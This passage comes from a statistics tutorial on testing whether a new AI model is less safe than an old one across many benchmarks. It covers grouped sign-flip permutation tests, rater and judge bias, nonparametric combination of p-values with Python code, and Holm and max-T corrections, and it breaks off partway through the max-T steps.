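Flipping shared prompts independently in each benchmark is a mistake because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two benchmarks are exact copies and the evaluator combines their p-values with Fisher's function. Independent flips then raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 9%. With five copies, the rate is about 16%.

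If one rater graded several benchmarks in the same session, the groups may have to account for the rater as well as the prompts, even if the benchmarks share no prompts.

### How much information correlated prompts carry

The design effect measures how much correlation within groups inflates the variance of an average. For groups of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of prompts in a group and r is the correlation between the score differences of two prompts in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

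If 400 prompts come in 50 groups of eight with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the prompts carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. Flipping all 400 separately will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level will then give a false alarm about 36% of the time.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse, because large groups carry more weight. The near-duplicates in *FUSE* all come from one source, whose 66 questions form 28 groups, the largest with 12 questions. Counting each of the other 134 questions as its own group gives 162 groups, and *FUSE* concludes that intervals based on 200 independent questions are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That correction seems too small for an average over all 200 questions, where the group of 12 has twelve times the weight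 of a single question. If score differences within each group were perfectly correlated, the effective sample size would be 82 and the factor would be 1.56. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Flipping whole groups accounts for the correlation without estimating it.

The same formula applies to repeated answers to one prompt. Repetition helps because models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Souly and colleagues put the same prompt to GPT-4 three times at this setting and got three different answers. But once each prompt has several runs, new prompts usually help more than further repetition. Anthropic's 61 malicious coding prompts had ten runs each. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 610 runs would give about as much information as 111 independent prompts, and even unlimited runs would give only as much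 as 122.

### A worked case from a deployment benchmark

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used grouped sign flips to compare AI models. Its 136 tasks involve configuring software to run correctly on servers. The benchmark does not measure safety, but it has the same statistical problem because its tasks fall into 14 families of 3 to 18, and tasks in the same family share structure.

For each task, the score difference is 1 if only the first model solved it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The test statistic is

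T = (1/n) Σ σ_f Σ dᵢ

where n is the number of tasks, dᵢ is the score difference on task i, the inner sum runs over the tasks in family f, and σ_f is the family's sign. In the observed data every sign is +1. Under the null hypothesis each family's sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1. This assumes that the model labels are exchangeable at the level of the family.

Fourteen families give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough for a computer to list them all. This gives an exact p-value and requires fewer patterns than the 20,000 random ones Ding and colleagues originally planned to use. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns for which T is at least as far from zero as the observed value.

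| Comparison | Tasks solved | Patterns at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 and 72 | 24 of 16,384 | 0.0015 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 and 99 | 9,728 of 16,384 | 0.59 |

The 30-task lead is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while the three-task lead is no evidence of a difference. Grouping matters even if tasks in the same family are only weakly correlated. With families of these sizes, a correlation of 0.1 would make the 136 tasks only as informative as about 66 independent ones. Each model attempted each task once, so Ding and colleagues could not estimate how much the results would vary across repeated attempts.

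In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this kind of grouping. They compared the speed of programs written by 13 models (78 pairs), each of which solved the same problems in seven programming languages. They used the bootstrap, which resamples the data instead of relabelling them, once on individual problem-language combinations and once on whole problems. Resampling whole problems reduced the number of pairs with a significant difference from 53 to 42 on a set of 99 problems, and from 33 to 21 on a set of ten larger programs. Some of the lost differences may be real, but resampling individual combinations overstated the evidence for them.

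Larger units also limit how small a p-value can be. With G groups there are 2ᴳ sign patterns, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/2ᴳ. The minimum is 0.063 with four groups, which is above the 0.05 threshold, and 0.031 with five. Groups whose total difference is zero don't count towards G, because flipping them changes nothing. This can leave few usable groups on safety benchmarks where both models rarely fail. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts but a difference in only four groups cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level.

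### Raters and AI judges

Suppose one rater scores both models' answers to a prompt without knowing which model wrote which. If the rater's leniency raises the scores from a and b to a + L and b + L, their difference is still b − a. The evaluator can therefore usually flip prompt groups as before.

Rater bias does not cancel if different raters score the two models. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. HarmBench's judge scored answers 0.013 too high on average, and a judge based on a GPT-4 prompt scored them 0.208 too high. An evaluator who reused model A's old scores from the first judge and graded model B with the second could find a difference of about 0.2 between identical models. No permutation can correct this, because the rater changes whenever the model does. The evaluator has to grade both sets of answers with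 the same judge.

Drift over time causes the same problem. Human raters become stricter or more relaxed, and Souly and colleagues warn that results from a judge hosted by another company may not be reproducible if the company changes it. It is safest to grade both models' answers in the same session, in random order, with a fixed version of the judge.

If scores are yes-or-no and the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g, where f is the share of harmless answers the judge marks as harmful and g is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmless. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompts with answers. The best judge, Llama-3-70B, had an f of 11.6% and a g of 5.5%, so a true gap of 5 points would appear as about 4.1. Llama Guard's rates were 9.0% and 60.9%, which would shrink the same gap to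 1.5 points. The test remains valid with either judge, since a true difference of zero stays at zero, but a poor judge makes real regressions much harder to detect.

A rater's preferences can affect the score difference between the models. One rater may dislike long answers and another blunt ones. If model B writes longer answers, the first rater's whole batch will shift against it. If these preferences vary between raters and are equally likely to favour either model, the evaluator should flip each rater's batch as a whole. If every rater has the same preference, the judging is biased towards one model, and flipping batches does not help.

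Flipping by batch requires enough batches to allow a small p-value. Five raters with one batch each give 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031. The batches should also contain whole prompt groups, because splitting related prompts between raters can link all the batches into a single unit.

The evaluator can also have every rater score every answer and use the median or average score. Souly and colleagues did this with five human raters and took the median. With these combined scores, the evaluator can flip prompt groups, but the conclusion applies to that panel, and other raters' scores might lead to a different one.

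### Checkpoints and training runs

Whether a shared checkpoint changes the unit to swap depends on the question.

If a developer wants to know whether the new checkpoint is less safe than the old one, differences that arose by chance in training count, because users will experience them too. The evaluator can therefore swap the two checkpoints' labels on whole prompt groups, and the conclusion applies to those two checkpoints.

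If the question is whether a new training method makes models less safe, chance variation between training runs is noise. That variation affects all of a run's results, so the unit swapped has to be the entire run. With one run per method, there is only one pair to swap, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2, however many prompts are used.

Using several checkpoints from the same run does not solve the problem. They share a starting point, a data order and most of their training history, so their scores are usually highly correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, ten checkpoints would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent runs.

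To compare methods, the evaluator needs independent training runs. The evaluator averages each run's scores within each benchmark, then permutes the method labels across runs, keeping all of a run's benchmark scores together. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs get the first method's label.

| Runs per method | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
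|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

With three runs per method, a result can be significant at the 0.05 level only if the observed assignment is the most extreme of all 20. A two-sided test cannot reach 0.05, because its smallest p-value is 0.1. To meet Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0025 for 20 benchmarks, the evaluator would need six runs per method. The test treats the prompts as fixed, so it supports a claim about new runs on those prompts.

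*Similar Models Learn Differently* shows why it matters which part of training a developer repeats. The study compares models trained on different text near the end of pretraining, measuring how much safety each loses after the same later training. For one comparison, the researchers repeated the later training with three random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in training) and reported the average safety loss and its standard deviation. For two conditions, the averages differed slightly from those in an earlier set of runs under the same conditions. Repeating only the later training shows how much results vary from a given pretrained checkpoint, but not how much they would vary if the researchers repeated pretraining too.

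Runs that start from the same base model are also related. Suppose a developer applies methods A and B to each of five base models. If one base model is unusually likely to discuss weapons, both models derived from it probably will be too. Relabelling all ten runs freely would be wrong, because it could assign both models derived from one base model to method A. The evaluator should instead take the difference between the two scores for each base model and flip the signs of these differences. Subtraction removes any effect of the base model that is the same for both scores.

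Pairing reduces the number of possible assignments. Five pairs allow 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031, compared with 0.004 for ten unrelated runs. With three pairs, it is 0.125. Pairing may still give more power if the base models vary a lot, provided there are at least five pairs. If all the runs start from one base model, the evaluator can relabel them freely because they are all related in the same way. The conclusion then applies only to methods used on that base model.

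## Testing each benchmark and combining the results into one test

After settling the prompt groups, the evaluator can put the data into one table with a row for each group and a column for each benchmark. Each cell holds the sum of the group's score differences on that benchmark, or zero if the group has no prompts there. Nonparametric combination works on this table in two phases, neither of which requires new answers from the models.

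### Phase one: a p-value for each benchmark

Let S_gk be the sum for group g on benchmark k, and let nₖ be the number of prompts in the benchmark. The simplest statistic is the mean score difference,

Tₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ S_gk

where the sum runs over the groups. If a benchmark's published score is an average over prompts, this is simply the gap between the two models' scores. The evaluator recalculates it under B synchronised flips, which gives every benchmark B further values of its statistic.

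Because benchmarks use different scales, the evaluator may prefer a standardised statistic:

zₖ = Σ S_gk / √(Σ S_gk²)

Reversing a sign does not change a square, so the denominator is the same under every flip. The raw and standardised statistics therefore put the flips in the same order and give the same p-value. The paired t statistic calculated from G group sums also gives this p-value, because it equals zₖ√((G − 1)/(G − zₖ²)), which increases with zₖ. Standardising matters when the evaluator adds or compares the statistics themselves, because a benchmark scored from 0 to 10 could otherwise outweigh one scored yes or no. It also matters when comparing independent training runs, because the two methods' scores may have different variances.

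The sign-flip test remains valid when prompt groups differ in size, even though a group of twelve prompts usually has a more variable sum than a single prompt. Pesarin and Salmaso point out that the test only requires each unit's difference to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, whereas the paired t test requires all differences to follow one normal distribution.

The one-sided p-value for benchmark k is

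pₖ = (1 + number of flips with a statistic of at least Tₖ) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the observed labelling along with the B random ones, because it is also a random arrangement if the models do not differ. Without the 1s, the p-value can be zero. That would mean the observed result is impossible under the null hypothesis, but the observed labelling is one of the arrangements possible under that hypothesis.

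This error can be serious when there are many tests, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis, the uncorrected fraction is equally likely to take any of the values 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on up to 1. It is therefore zero with probability 1/(B + 1), and a p-value of zero passes any threshold, however strict. With 100 flips, that probability is about 1%, four times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for 20 benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, the family-wise error rate is about 18% instead of 5%. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations produces about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene has an effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

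In *Exact testing with random permutations*, Hemerik and Goeman (2014) proved that the corrected formula is valid for randomly drawn flips and identified a condition that Phipson and Smyth had left out. The full set of allowed flips must form a mathematical group, meaning that it includes leaving the data unchanged, every flip can be undone, and two flips in succession are equivalent to another flip in the set. The set of all sign patterns meets this condition, but the set of balanced patterns, which reverse exactly half of the prompt groups, does not. Hemerik and Goeman warn that using only balanced permutations can produce too many false alarms.

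The number of flips limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 flips, the minimum is 0.001. The number of prompt groups, G, sets another limit of 1/2ᴳ, which extra flips cannot lower. Ten groups have 1,024 sign patterns, so 10,000 random flips will reproduce the observed pattern about ten times, and the p-value will stay near 0.001. With so few groups, it is better to list every pattern, as Ding and colleagues did.

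With many groups, 9,999 flips is a reasonable choice, since a p-value near 0.05 then has a standard error of about 0.002. The test plan should state the number of flips, because an evaluator who keeps drawing more flips until the result is significant will raise the false-alarm rate.

### Yes-or-no benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks count each answer as either safe or unsafe. If every prompt is its own group, the score difference is +1 when only model B failed, −1 when only model A failed and 0 when the models agree. Flips leave the zeros alone and give every other difference an even chance of either sign. Suppose only B failed on x prompts, and the models disagreed on n prompts in all. With every sign pattern counted, the p-value is the probability of at least x heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

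p = (1/2ⁿ) Σ C(n, i), summed over i from x to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. This is the one-sided exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. It depends only on the disagreements, however many prompts the benchmark has.

The test is conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its threshold allows, because only a few p-values are possible. If the models disagree on 12 prompts and B failed on 9 of them, the p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If B failed on 10, it is 79/4,096, or 0.019. No p-value between these two is possible, so a test at the 0.05 level has a true false-alarm rate of 1.9%.

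Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, measured this loss for the two-sided test in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. At the 0.05 level, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed count. In the example with 9 failures out of 12, it lowers the p-value from 0.073 to 0.046. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but in these scenarios the rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues caution that their averages heavily weight proportions near 0 and 1, which they consider less typical of real studies but which are common on safety benchmarks.

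In nonparametric combination, the evaluator can use mid-p values in phase two and still keep the exact guarantee, because the final p-value comes from ranking the combined results. The combined test also tends to be less conservative than the individual benchmark tests because it has more possible outcomes. Twelve disagreements on one benchmark allow only 13 different counts, but two such benchmarks with no shared prompts allow 169 pairs of counts.

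### Phase two: from many p-values to one

Fisher's method combines the p-values into the statistic −2 Σ ln pₖ, which can be compared with a chi-squared table only if the partial tests are independent. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that ignoring dependence often severely distorts the false-alarm rate. According to *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026), correcting Fisher's method for dependence typically requires either the joint distribution of the tests under the null hypothesis or heavy computation with resampled data.

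Nonparametric combination reuses the resampled data from phase one to find out how large Fisher's number tends to be by chance. The evaluator treats each flip in turn as if it were the observed result. On each benchmark, the evaluator ranks that flip's statistic against those of all the other flips to get a p-value. Caughey, Dafoe and Seawright (2017), who introduce the method to political scientists in *Nonparametric Combination (NPC)*, call these "pseudo p-values".

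The full procedure is as follows, with the observed labelling numbered as flip 0.

1. Make the table of group sums, with one row per prompt group and one column per benchmark.
2. Calculate the observed statistic Tₖ₀ for every benchmark.
3. For each flip b from 1 to B, draw one random sign per group, apply it to the whole row, and recalculate every benchmark's statistic to get Tₖᵦ.
4. For every benchmark k and every flip b from 0 to B, let pₖᵦ be the share of the B + 1 statistics on that benchmark that are at least as large as Tₖᵦ.
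5. For every flip b from 0 to B, apply the combining function to the p-values of all the benchmarks to get one number, Cᵦ.
6. The global p-value is the share of the B + 1 combined numbers that are at least as large as C₀.

These steps test for "worse anywhere". To test for "different anywhere", the evaluator uses the absolute value of each statistic in steps 2 and 3.

*Overview of Nonparametric Combination-Based Permutation Tests for Multivariate Multi-Sample Problems* (Arboretti Giancristofaro and Brombin, 2014) divides by B without adding 1 in the last step of its algorithm, so the global p-value can be zero. Caughey and colleagues leave out the 1s for the partial tests as well, and recommend a small adjustment to keep Fisher's function from taking the logarithm of zero. Including flip 0 in every ranking solves both problems.

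In Python, the procedure takes only a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import rankdata

def npc_fisher(S, B=9999, seed=1):
    # S: group sums, one row per prompt group, one column per benchmark
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    signs = rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(B + 1, S.shape[0]))
    signs[0] = 1                              # flip 0: observed labelling
    T = np.round(signs @ S, 9)                # rounding keeps exact ties tied
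    p = rankdata(-T, method="max", axis=0) / (B + 1)
    C = -2 * np.log(p).sum(axis=1)            # Fisher's combining function
    return p[0], np.mean(C >= C[0] - 1e-9)    # partial p-values, global p-value
```

The calculation is fast. Caughey and colleagues report about five seconds for 100 observations, 10 outcomes and 10,000 permutations on a 2014 laptop.

### How the shared flips carry the dependence

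Under random flips, the signs of different groups are independent and average zero. The correlation between the statistics for benchmarks j and k, taken over all possible flips, is therefore

r_jk = Σ S_gj S_gk / √(Σ S_gj² × Σ S_gk²)

The numerator is large when the same groups shift the results on both benchmarks in the same direction. If the evaluator drew separate signs for each benchmark, each product in the numerator would be multiplied by its own random sign, and the correlation would be zero regardless of the data.

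The invented example with charity and phishing prompts shows this. The charity group's sums were +3 for harmful requests, +6 for jailbreaks and −1 for over-refusal. The phishing group's sums, in the same order, were −3, −1 and 0. The formula gives a correlation of 21/√(18 × 37), or about 0.81, between harmful requests and jailbreaks, and −0.71 between harmful requests and over-refusal.

The evaluator does not need to calculate these correlations, because the flipped statistics already reflect them. A real difference between the models raises r_jk a little if it affects the same groups on both benchmarks. This can slightly reduce power, but it cannot cause false alarms under the global null hypothesis, where there is no such difference.

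The clearest way to test the method is to enter the same benchmark twice. If its p-value is 0.05, Fisher's number is −2(ln 0.05 + ln 0.05), or 11.98, and the chi-squared table with four degrees of freedom gives a global p-value of 0.0175. The second copy adds no information, but it makes the evidence look stronger by cutting the p-value to about a third. With ten copies, the table gives a p-value below 0.00001.

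In nonparametric combination, the two copies have equal p-values under every flip, so the combined number is always −4 ln p. It reaches 11.98 only when p is 0.05 or less, which happens in 5% of the flips. The global p-value is therefore 0.05, no matter how many copies the evaluator adds.

Dependence between tests can also strengthen the combined evidence. Caughey and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in Benin in which presidential candidates varied their campaigns across 24 villages. The candidates' average vote share was 69% with policy campaigns, 74% with campaigns that mixed policy and clientelist appeals (offers of targeted benefits in return for support), and 84% with purely clientelist campaigns. Permutation tests gave p-values of 0.22 for the first increase and 0.03 for the second. Fisher's textbook formula would combine these into 0.04, but nonparametric combination gave a p-value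 below 0.01. The mixed campaign is the upper end of one comparison and the lower end of the other, so a chance result that widens one gap narrows the other, and two positive gaps are less likely to arise by chance than if the comparisons were independent.

The same applies to harmful compliance and over-refusal, which tend to move in opposite directions. The table below shows the combined p-value for two benchmarks that each have a p-value of 0.05. It assumes normally distributed test statistics and uses Stouffer's combining function, which adds z-scores.

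| Correlation between the two statistics | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 0.010 |
| −0.5 | 0.0005 |

### Choosing a combining function

The combining function determines which kinds of decline the test is good at detecting. It does not affect the false-alarm rate, provided the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. In the table below, wₖ is a weight, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score, so Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05) is 1.645.

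| Function | Combined number |
|---|---|
| Fisher | −2 Σ ln pₖ |
| Tippett | the largest 1 − pₖ |
| Stouffer, also called Liptak | Σ Φ⁻¹(1 − pₖ) |
| Direct | Σ zₖ |
| Weighted Fisher | −2 Σ wₖ ln pₖ |
| Weighted Stouffer | Σ wₖ Φ⁻¹(1 − pₖ) |

Tippett's function uses only the smallest p-value, so it is closely related to the max-T procedure for finding which benchmarks differ. Stouffer's function breaks down when a p-value is 1, as it is for the lowest-ranked flip on each benchmark, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. Subtracting half a rank, or 1/(2(B + 1)), from every p-value keeps the results finite. The direct function adds the statistics themselves without converting them to p-values. Pesarin and Salmaso recommend it only when the statistics have approximately the same distribution under permutation, which usually means standardising them first.

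The global p-values below show how the functions differ on twelve independent benchmarks under three patterns of evidence. They come from the textbook formulas, which are correct for independent tests.

| Partial p-values | Tippett | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.001, eleven at 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Three at 0.005, nine at 0.6 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.058 |
| All twelve at 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

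Tippett's function is best at detecting a sharp decline on one benchmark, and Stouffer's is best at detecting a slight decline on all of them. Fisher's lies between the two and does best when there are clear declines on a few benchmarks. With Stouffer's function, a p-value above 0.5 has a negative z-score, so improvements on some benchmarks offset declines on others. This is a drawback if the evaluator wants to know whether the new model is worse on anything.

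Caughey and colleagues recommend Fisher's function as the default. They suggest that researchers who choose another function should justify it and report Fisher's result too. This seems sensible for safety comparisons, unless a serious decline on a single benchmark would be enough to stop a release. In that case, Tippett's function matches the decision better.

#### Conditions a combining function must meet

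Pesarin and Salmaso list three conditions for a combining function whose large values count as evidence against the null hypothesis:

- Lowering any p-value never lowers the combined number.
- The combined number approaches its maximum, which may be infinite, when any single p-value approaches zero.
- For any significance level above zero, the threshold for rejection is finite and below that maximum.

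The second and third conditions ensure that overwhelming evidence on one benchmark is enough to reject the global null hypothesis. The average p-value meets the first condition but not the second. With two independent p-values, a combined test based on their average rejects at the 0.05 level only if they add up to less than √0.1, or about 0.32. If B is slightly better on one benchmark, with a p-value of 0.6, no decline on the other can produce a significant result. Caughey and colleagues also note that, judged by their average, p-values of 0.0000001 and 0.3 are slightly weaker evidence than 0.1 and 0.2.

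For each partial test, a real decline must also make a large statistic more likely, and the probability of detecting that decline must approach one as the number of prompt groups grows. Larger statistics must be stronger evidence of a decline in every test.

Pesarin and Salmaso also assume that a combining function treats every benchmark alike. Weighting the benchmarks removes this assumption without affecting the false-alarm rate, provided the test plan fixes the weights in advance. The plan could use Lin and Lin's density weights or give more weight to benchmarks where a failure would do more harm.

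### How much power the combined test has

Winkler and colleagues compared many combining functions in simulations of brain imaging studies. Each simulated study had 20 subjects and between 2 and 16 partial tests, with 500 relabellings of the data. They repeated each simulation 100 times, with 500 separate points in the image each time. Each real effect was large enough to give its partial test alone about a 50% chance of detecting it when the data were normally distributed.

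When no test had a real effect, every function kept the false-alarm rate at or below the intended level. When only one test had an effect, Tippett's function was generally the most powerful, and every function lost power as more tests without effects were added. With 16 tests, Fisher's function gained power fastest as the number of tests with effects grew. When every test had an effect, most functions quickly approached 100% power, but Tippett's did so more slowly with normally distributed data.

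The same pattern appeared in real data from the pain study described earlier. Tippett's function missed the widespread responses that Fisher's and Stouffer's functions detected, probably because the evidence was spread across all three partial tests.

These simulations used a simplified version of the method, which converts each statistic to an approximate p-value with a textbook formula instead of ranking it. Winkler and colleagues needed this version because storing every statistic for every point in a brain image takes a lot of space. An evaluator with 20 benchmarks and 10,000 flips needs to store only 200,000 numbers, so they can use the original version. The two versions had similar power in a separate simulation with two partial tests. Winkler and colleagues do not mention any correlation between the simulated tests, so their ranking of the functions may not hold for strongly correlated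 benchmarks.

They also tested Hotelling's T², the classical test for comparing several averages at once. It estimates the correlations between the outcomes from the data and uses them to measure how far the averages are from zero. When every partial test had an effect, the power of Hotelling's test rose at first and then fell as more partial tests were added, even though each one brought new evidence. With 20 subjects and 16 outcomes, Hotelling's test has to estimate 120 correlations from very little data.

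Pesarin and Salmaso found the same problem in a simulation with two groups of 10 subjects and uncorrelated normal variables, each with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Their combined test used the direct function with squared standardised differences. The table shows power at the 0.05 level.

| Number of variables | Hotelling's T² | Combined permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 24% |
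| 8 | 23% | 35% |
| 15 | 12% | 48% |
| 18 | 7% | 54% |
| 25 | undefined | 66% |

Hotelling's test works much better when a safety comparison has hundreds of prompt groups and 20 benchmarks. Nonparametric combination has the greatest advantage when there are few units to swap, as in a comparison of training methods with five runs each.

#### Adding benchmarks without adding prompts

The rising power in the last column illustrates what Pesarin and Salmaso call finite-sample consistency. The power of the combined test approaches 100% as the number of variables grows, even if the number of subjects stays fixed. For this to happen, all nonzero effects must point in the same direction. The total effect on the combined statistic must also keep growing as variables are added, while the statistic's chance variation stays under control.

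Salmaso (2015), in *Combination-Based Permutation Tests*, derives a rule of thumb from this property. Measuring V independent variables on m subjects gives about the same power as measuring one variable on V × m subjects, if the effect is the same for every variable. By this rule, 20 independent benchmarks with 50 prompt groups each would give about the same power as one benchmark with 1,000 groups.

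Real benchmarks fall short of this because they are correlated. In another of Pesarin and Salmaso's simulations, with two groups of five subjects and an effect of 0.5 on every variable, power at the 0.05 level was 98% with 20 independent normal variables. When each variable depended on the two before it, power was only 32% with 20 variables, 61% with 100, and 100% with 1,000.

In that simulation, the correlation faded between variables that were far apart in the sequence. An error shared by every benchmark, such as an AI judge's dislike of one model's style, does not fade. Suppose every benchmark's true decline equals one standard error, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.25, and the evaluator uses Stouffer's function. The average combined z-score is then

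K / √(K + 0.25K(K − 1))

for K benchmarks. With 20 benchmarks this is 1.86, which gives 59% power at the 0.05 level. With an unlimited number it approaches 2, so power never exceeds 64%. With 20 independent benchmarks it would be 4.47, and power would be over 99%. Finite-sample consistency fails in this case because the shared error grows as fast as the total effect.

*Dependency and truncated forms of combinations in multivariate combination-based permutation tests* (Arboretti Giancristofaro, Corain and Salmaso, 2016) confirmed in simulations with ordered categories, such as ratings from mild to severe, that power falls as correlation rises. The loss was smaller with Liptak's function or a truncated product, which multiplies only the p-values below a chosen cut-off.

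An evaluator should therefore not add benchmarks merely to gain power. A new benchmark helps if it measures a decline that the others measure poorly. It adds little if it largely repeats an existing benchmark, and it makes real declines elsewhere harder to detect if the models do not differ on it.

### Combining in more than one layer

An evaluator may not know in advance whether a decline will be sharp or widespread. But calculating the global p-value with each of Fisher's, Tippett's and Stouffer's functions and reporting the smallest would raise the false-alarm rate, in the worst case to almost 15%. Caughey and colleagues warn against choosing a function this way.

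Combining the results once more makes the search for the best function valid. For each function, the evaluator ranks the combined numbers across all the flips, as in step 4, which gives every flip one p-value per function. The smallest of a flip's three p-values becomes its new combined number. The final p-value is the share of flips, including flip 0, whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the observed one. This accounts for the search because the evaluator repeats it for every flip.

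With three functions, the final p-value is at most about three times the smallest of their p-values, and usually less because the functions tend to give similar results. In the earlier example with one sharp decline, Tippett's p-value of 0.012 would become at most 0.036, still below the 0.05 threshold, whereas Fisher's function alone gave 0.22.

*A permutation approach for ranking of multivariate populations* (2013) extends the idea by repeatedly feeding the results of several combining functions back into the same functions, until the p-value barely depends on which one is applied last. This took six rounds in the paper's example. For most evaluators, one extra layer with Tippett's function is probably enough and is easier to explain.

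Layers can also follow the structure of the data. Arboretti Giancristofaro and Brombin describe a study that compared antibiotics chosen for the specific infection with broad-spectrum ones in 334 patients with sepsis. The researchers divided the patients into four groups with similar risk factors and measured four outcomes, including death and length of stay. They could first combine the tests across outcomes within each group, or across groups for each outcome, and then merge the results into one global test.

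A safety evaluator could similarly combine the benchmarks within each domain, such as child safety, self-harm or jailbreaks, and then combine the domains. A domain with ten benchmarks would then have no more influence on the result than a domain with one. Each domain would also have its own p-value, but the evaluator would have to correct these p-values for multiple testing before making claims about individual domains.

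### Software

Before using a package, the evaluator should check how it relabels the data. Many permutation programs shuffle labels between two independent groups, which is wrong when both models answer the same prompts. If a program can permute within strata, the evaluator can get sign flips by making each prompt group a stratum with two rows, one for model A's total scores and one for model B's.

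- **Python.** The package permute has an `npc` function that takes the partial p-values and a table of statistics from the flips, so the evaluator can generate the flips separately. According to permute's *Nonparametric combination of tests*, it offers the functions of Fisher, Liptak and Tippett, accepts custom ones, and adds the 1s to the p-value by default.
- **R.** Caughey's *NPC* (2019) implements the method described by Caughey and colleagues. The package permutest, which CRAN's *Run Permutation Tests and Construct Associated Confidence Intervals* documents, has options for strata and for going through every permutation. It uses Fisher's function and 10,000 permutations by default.
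- **Matlab and Octave.** PALM, the free program by Winkler and colleagues, handles sign flips directly, though its authors designed it for brain images. The University of Padova's *NPC TEST 2.0 demo copy* page has Matlab code for paired samples with continuous or yes-or-no data.
- **SAS.** Arboretti Giancristofaro and Brombin offer a macro on request, with options for paired data, weights, strata and missing values.

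The `inverse_n_weight` function in permute divides each p-value by the square root of its sample size and adds up the results, so it gives larger samples less weight. Like the average, it is a weighted sum of p-values, so strong evidence on one benchmark may not be enough for rejection. The package can check whether a custom combining function decreases as each p-value rises, but that covers only the first of Pesarin and Salmaso's three conditions.

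## Finding which benchmarks differ with a step-down procedure

When the global test rejects, the evaluator knows that the models differ on at least one benchmark, but not which. Reporting every benchmark with a partial-test p-value of 0.05 or less can then produce many false findings. Suppose model B is far worse than model A on one benchmark out of 20 and identical on the other 19. The global test will almost always reject, correctly, but the other 19 partial tests are still uncorrected. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

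This two-stage approach has only weak control of the family-wise error rate, meaning the rate stays at or below 5% when every null hypothesis is true. Strong control keeps it there whichever null hypotheses are true. Romano and Wolf (2005) note in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that people often ignore the distinction.

Weak control is sometimes enough. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* corrects for a researcher's freedom to choose among many analyses, and does not treat weak control as a drawback for that purpose. But an evaluator who publishes a list of regressions needs strong control, because some of the regressions will usually be real and readers will act on each one separately.

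### Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections

Bonferroni's correction, which sets the threshold at 0.05/K for K benchmarks, has strong control. If m of the null hypotheses are true, the chance of rejecting at least one of them is at most m × 0.05/K, which is never more than 0.05.

The correction is stricter than it needs to be when some of the models' differences are real, because only true null hypotheses can produce false findings. Sture Holm's 1979 step-down procedure uses this fact. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects only the null hypotheses tested before it.

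With 20 benchmarks, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, the same as Bonferroni's. If eight benchmarks pass, the threshold for the ninth is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. A regression with the ninth-smallest p-value, 0.004, would therefore be significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's. Holm's method finds every difference that Bonferroni's does, so there is no statistical reason to prefer the older method.

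Relaxing the threshold after each rejection still keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 0.05. Suppose again that m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects one of them, none of the m has been rejected yet, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of their m p-values falls that low is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05.

This argument holds however the tests depend on one another, so Holm's procedure requires only valid partial p-values. However, it cannot use that dependence to gain power. With 20 copies of one benchmark, it misses a regression with a p-value of 0.01, just as Bonferroni's correction does.

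### The max-T procedure

Westfall and Young's step-down method replaces Holm's fixed thresholds with thresholds calculated from the synchronised flips. The max-T version uses the standardised statistic zₖ from the previous section and the same table of flipped statistics, where flip 0 is again the observed labelling.

1. Order the benchmarks by their observed statistics, from largest to smallest.
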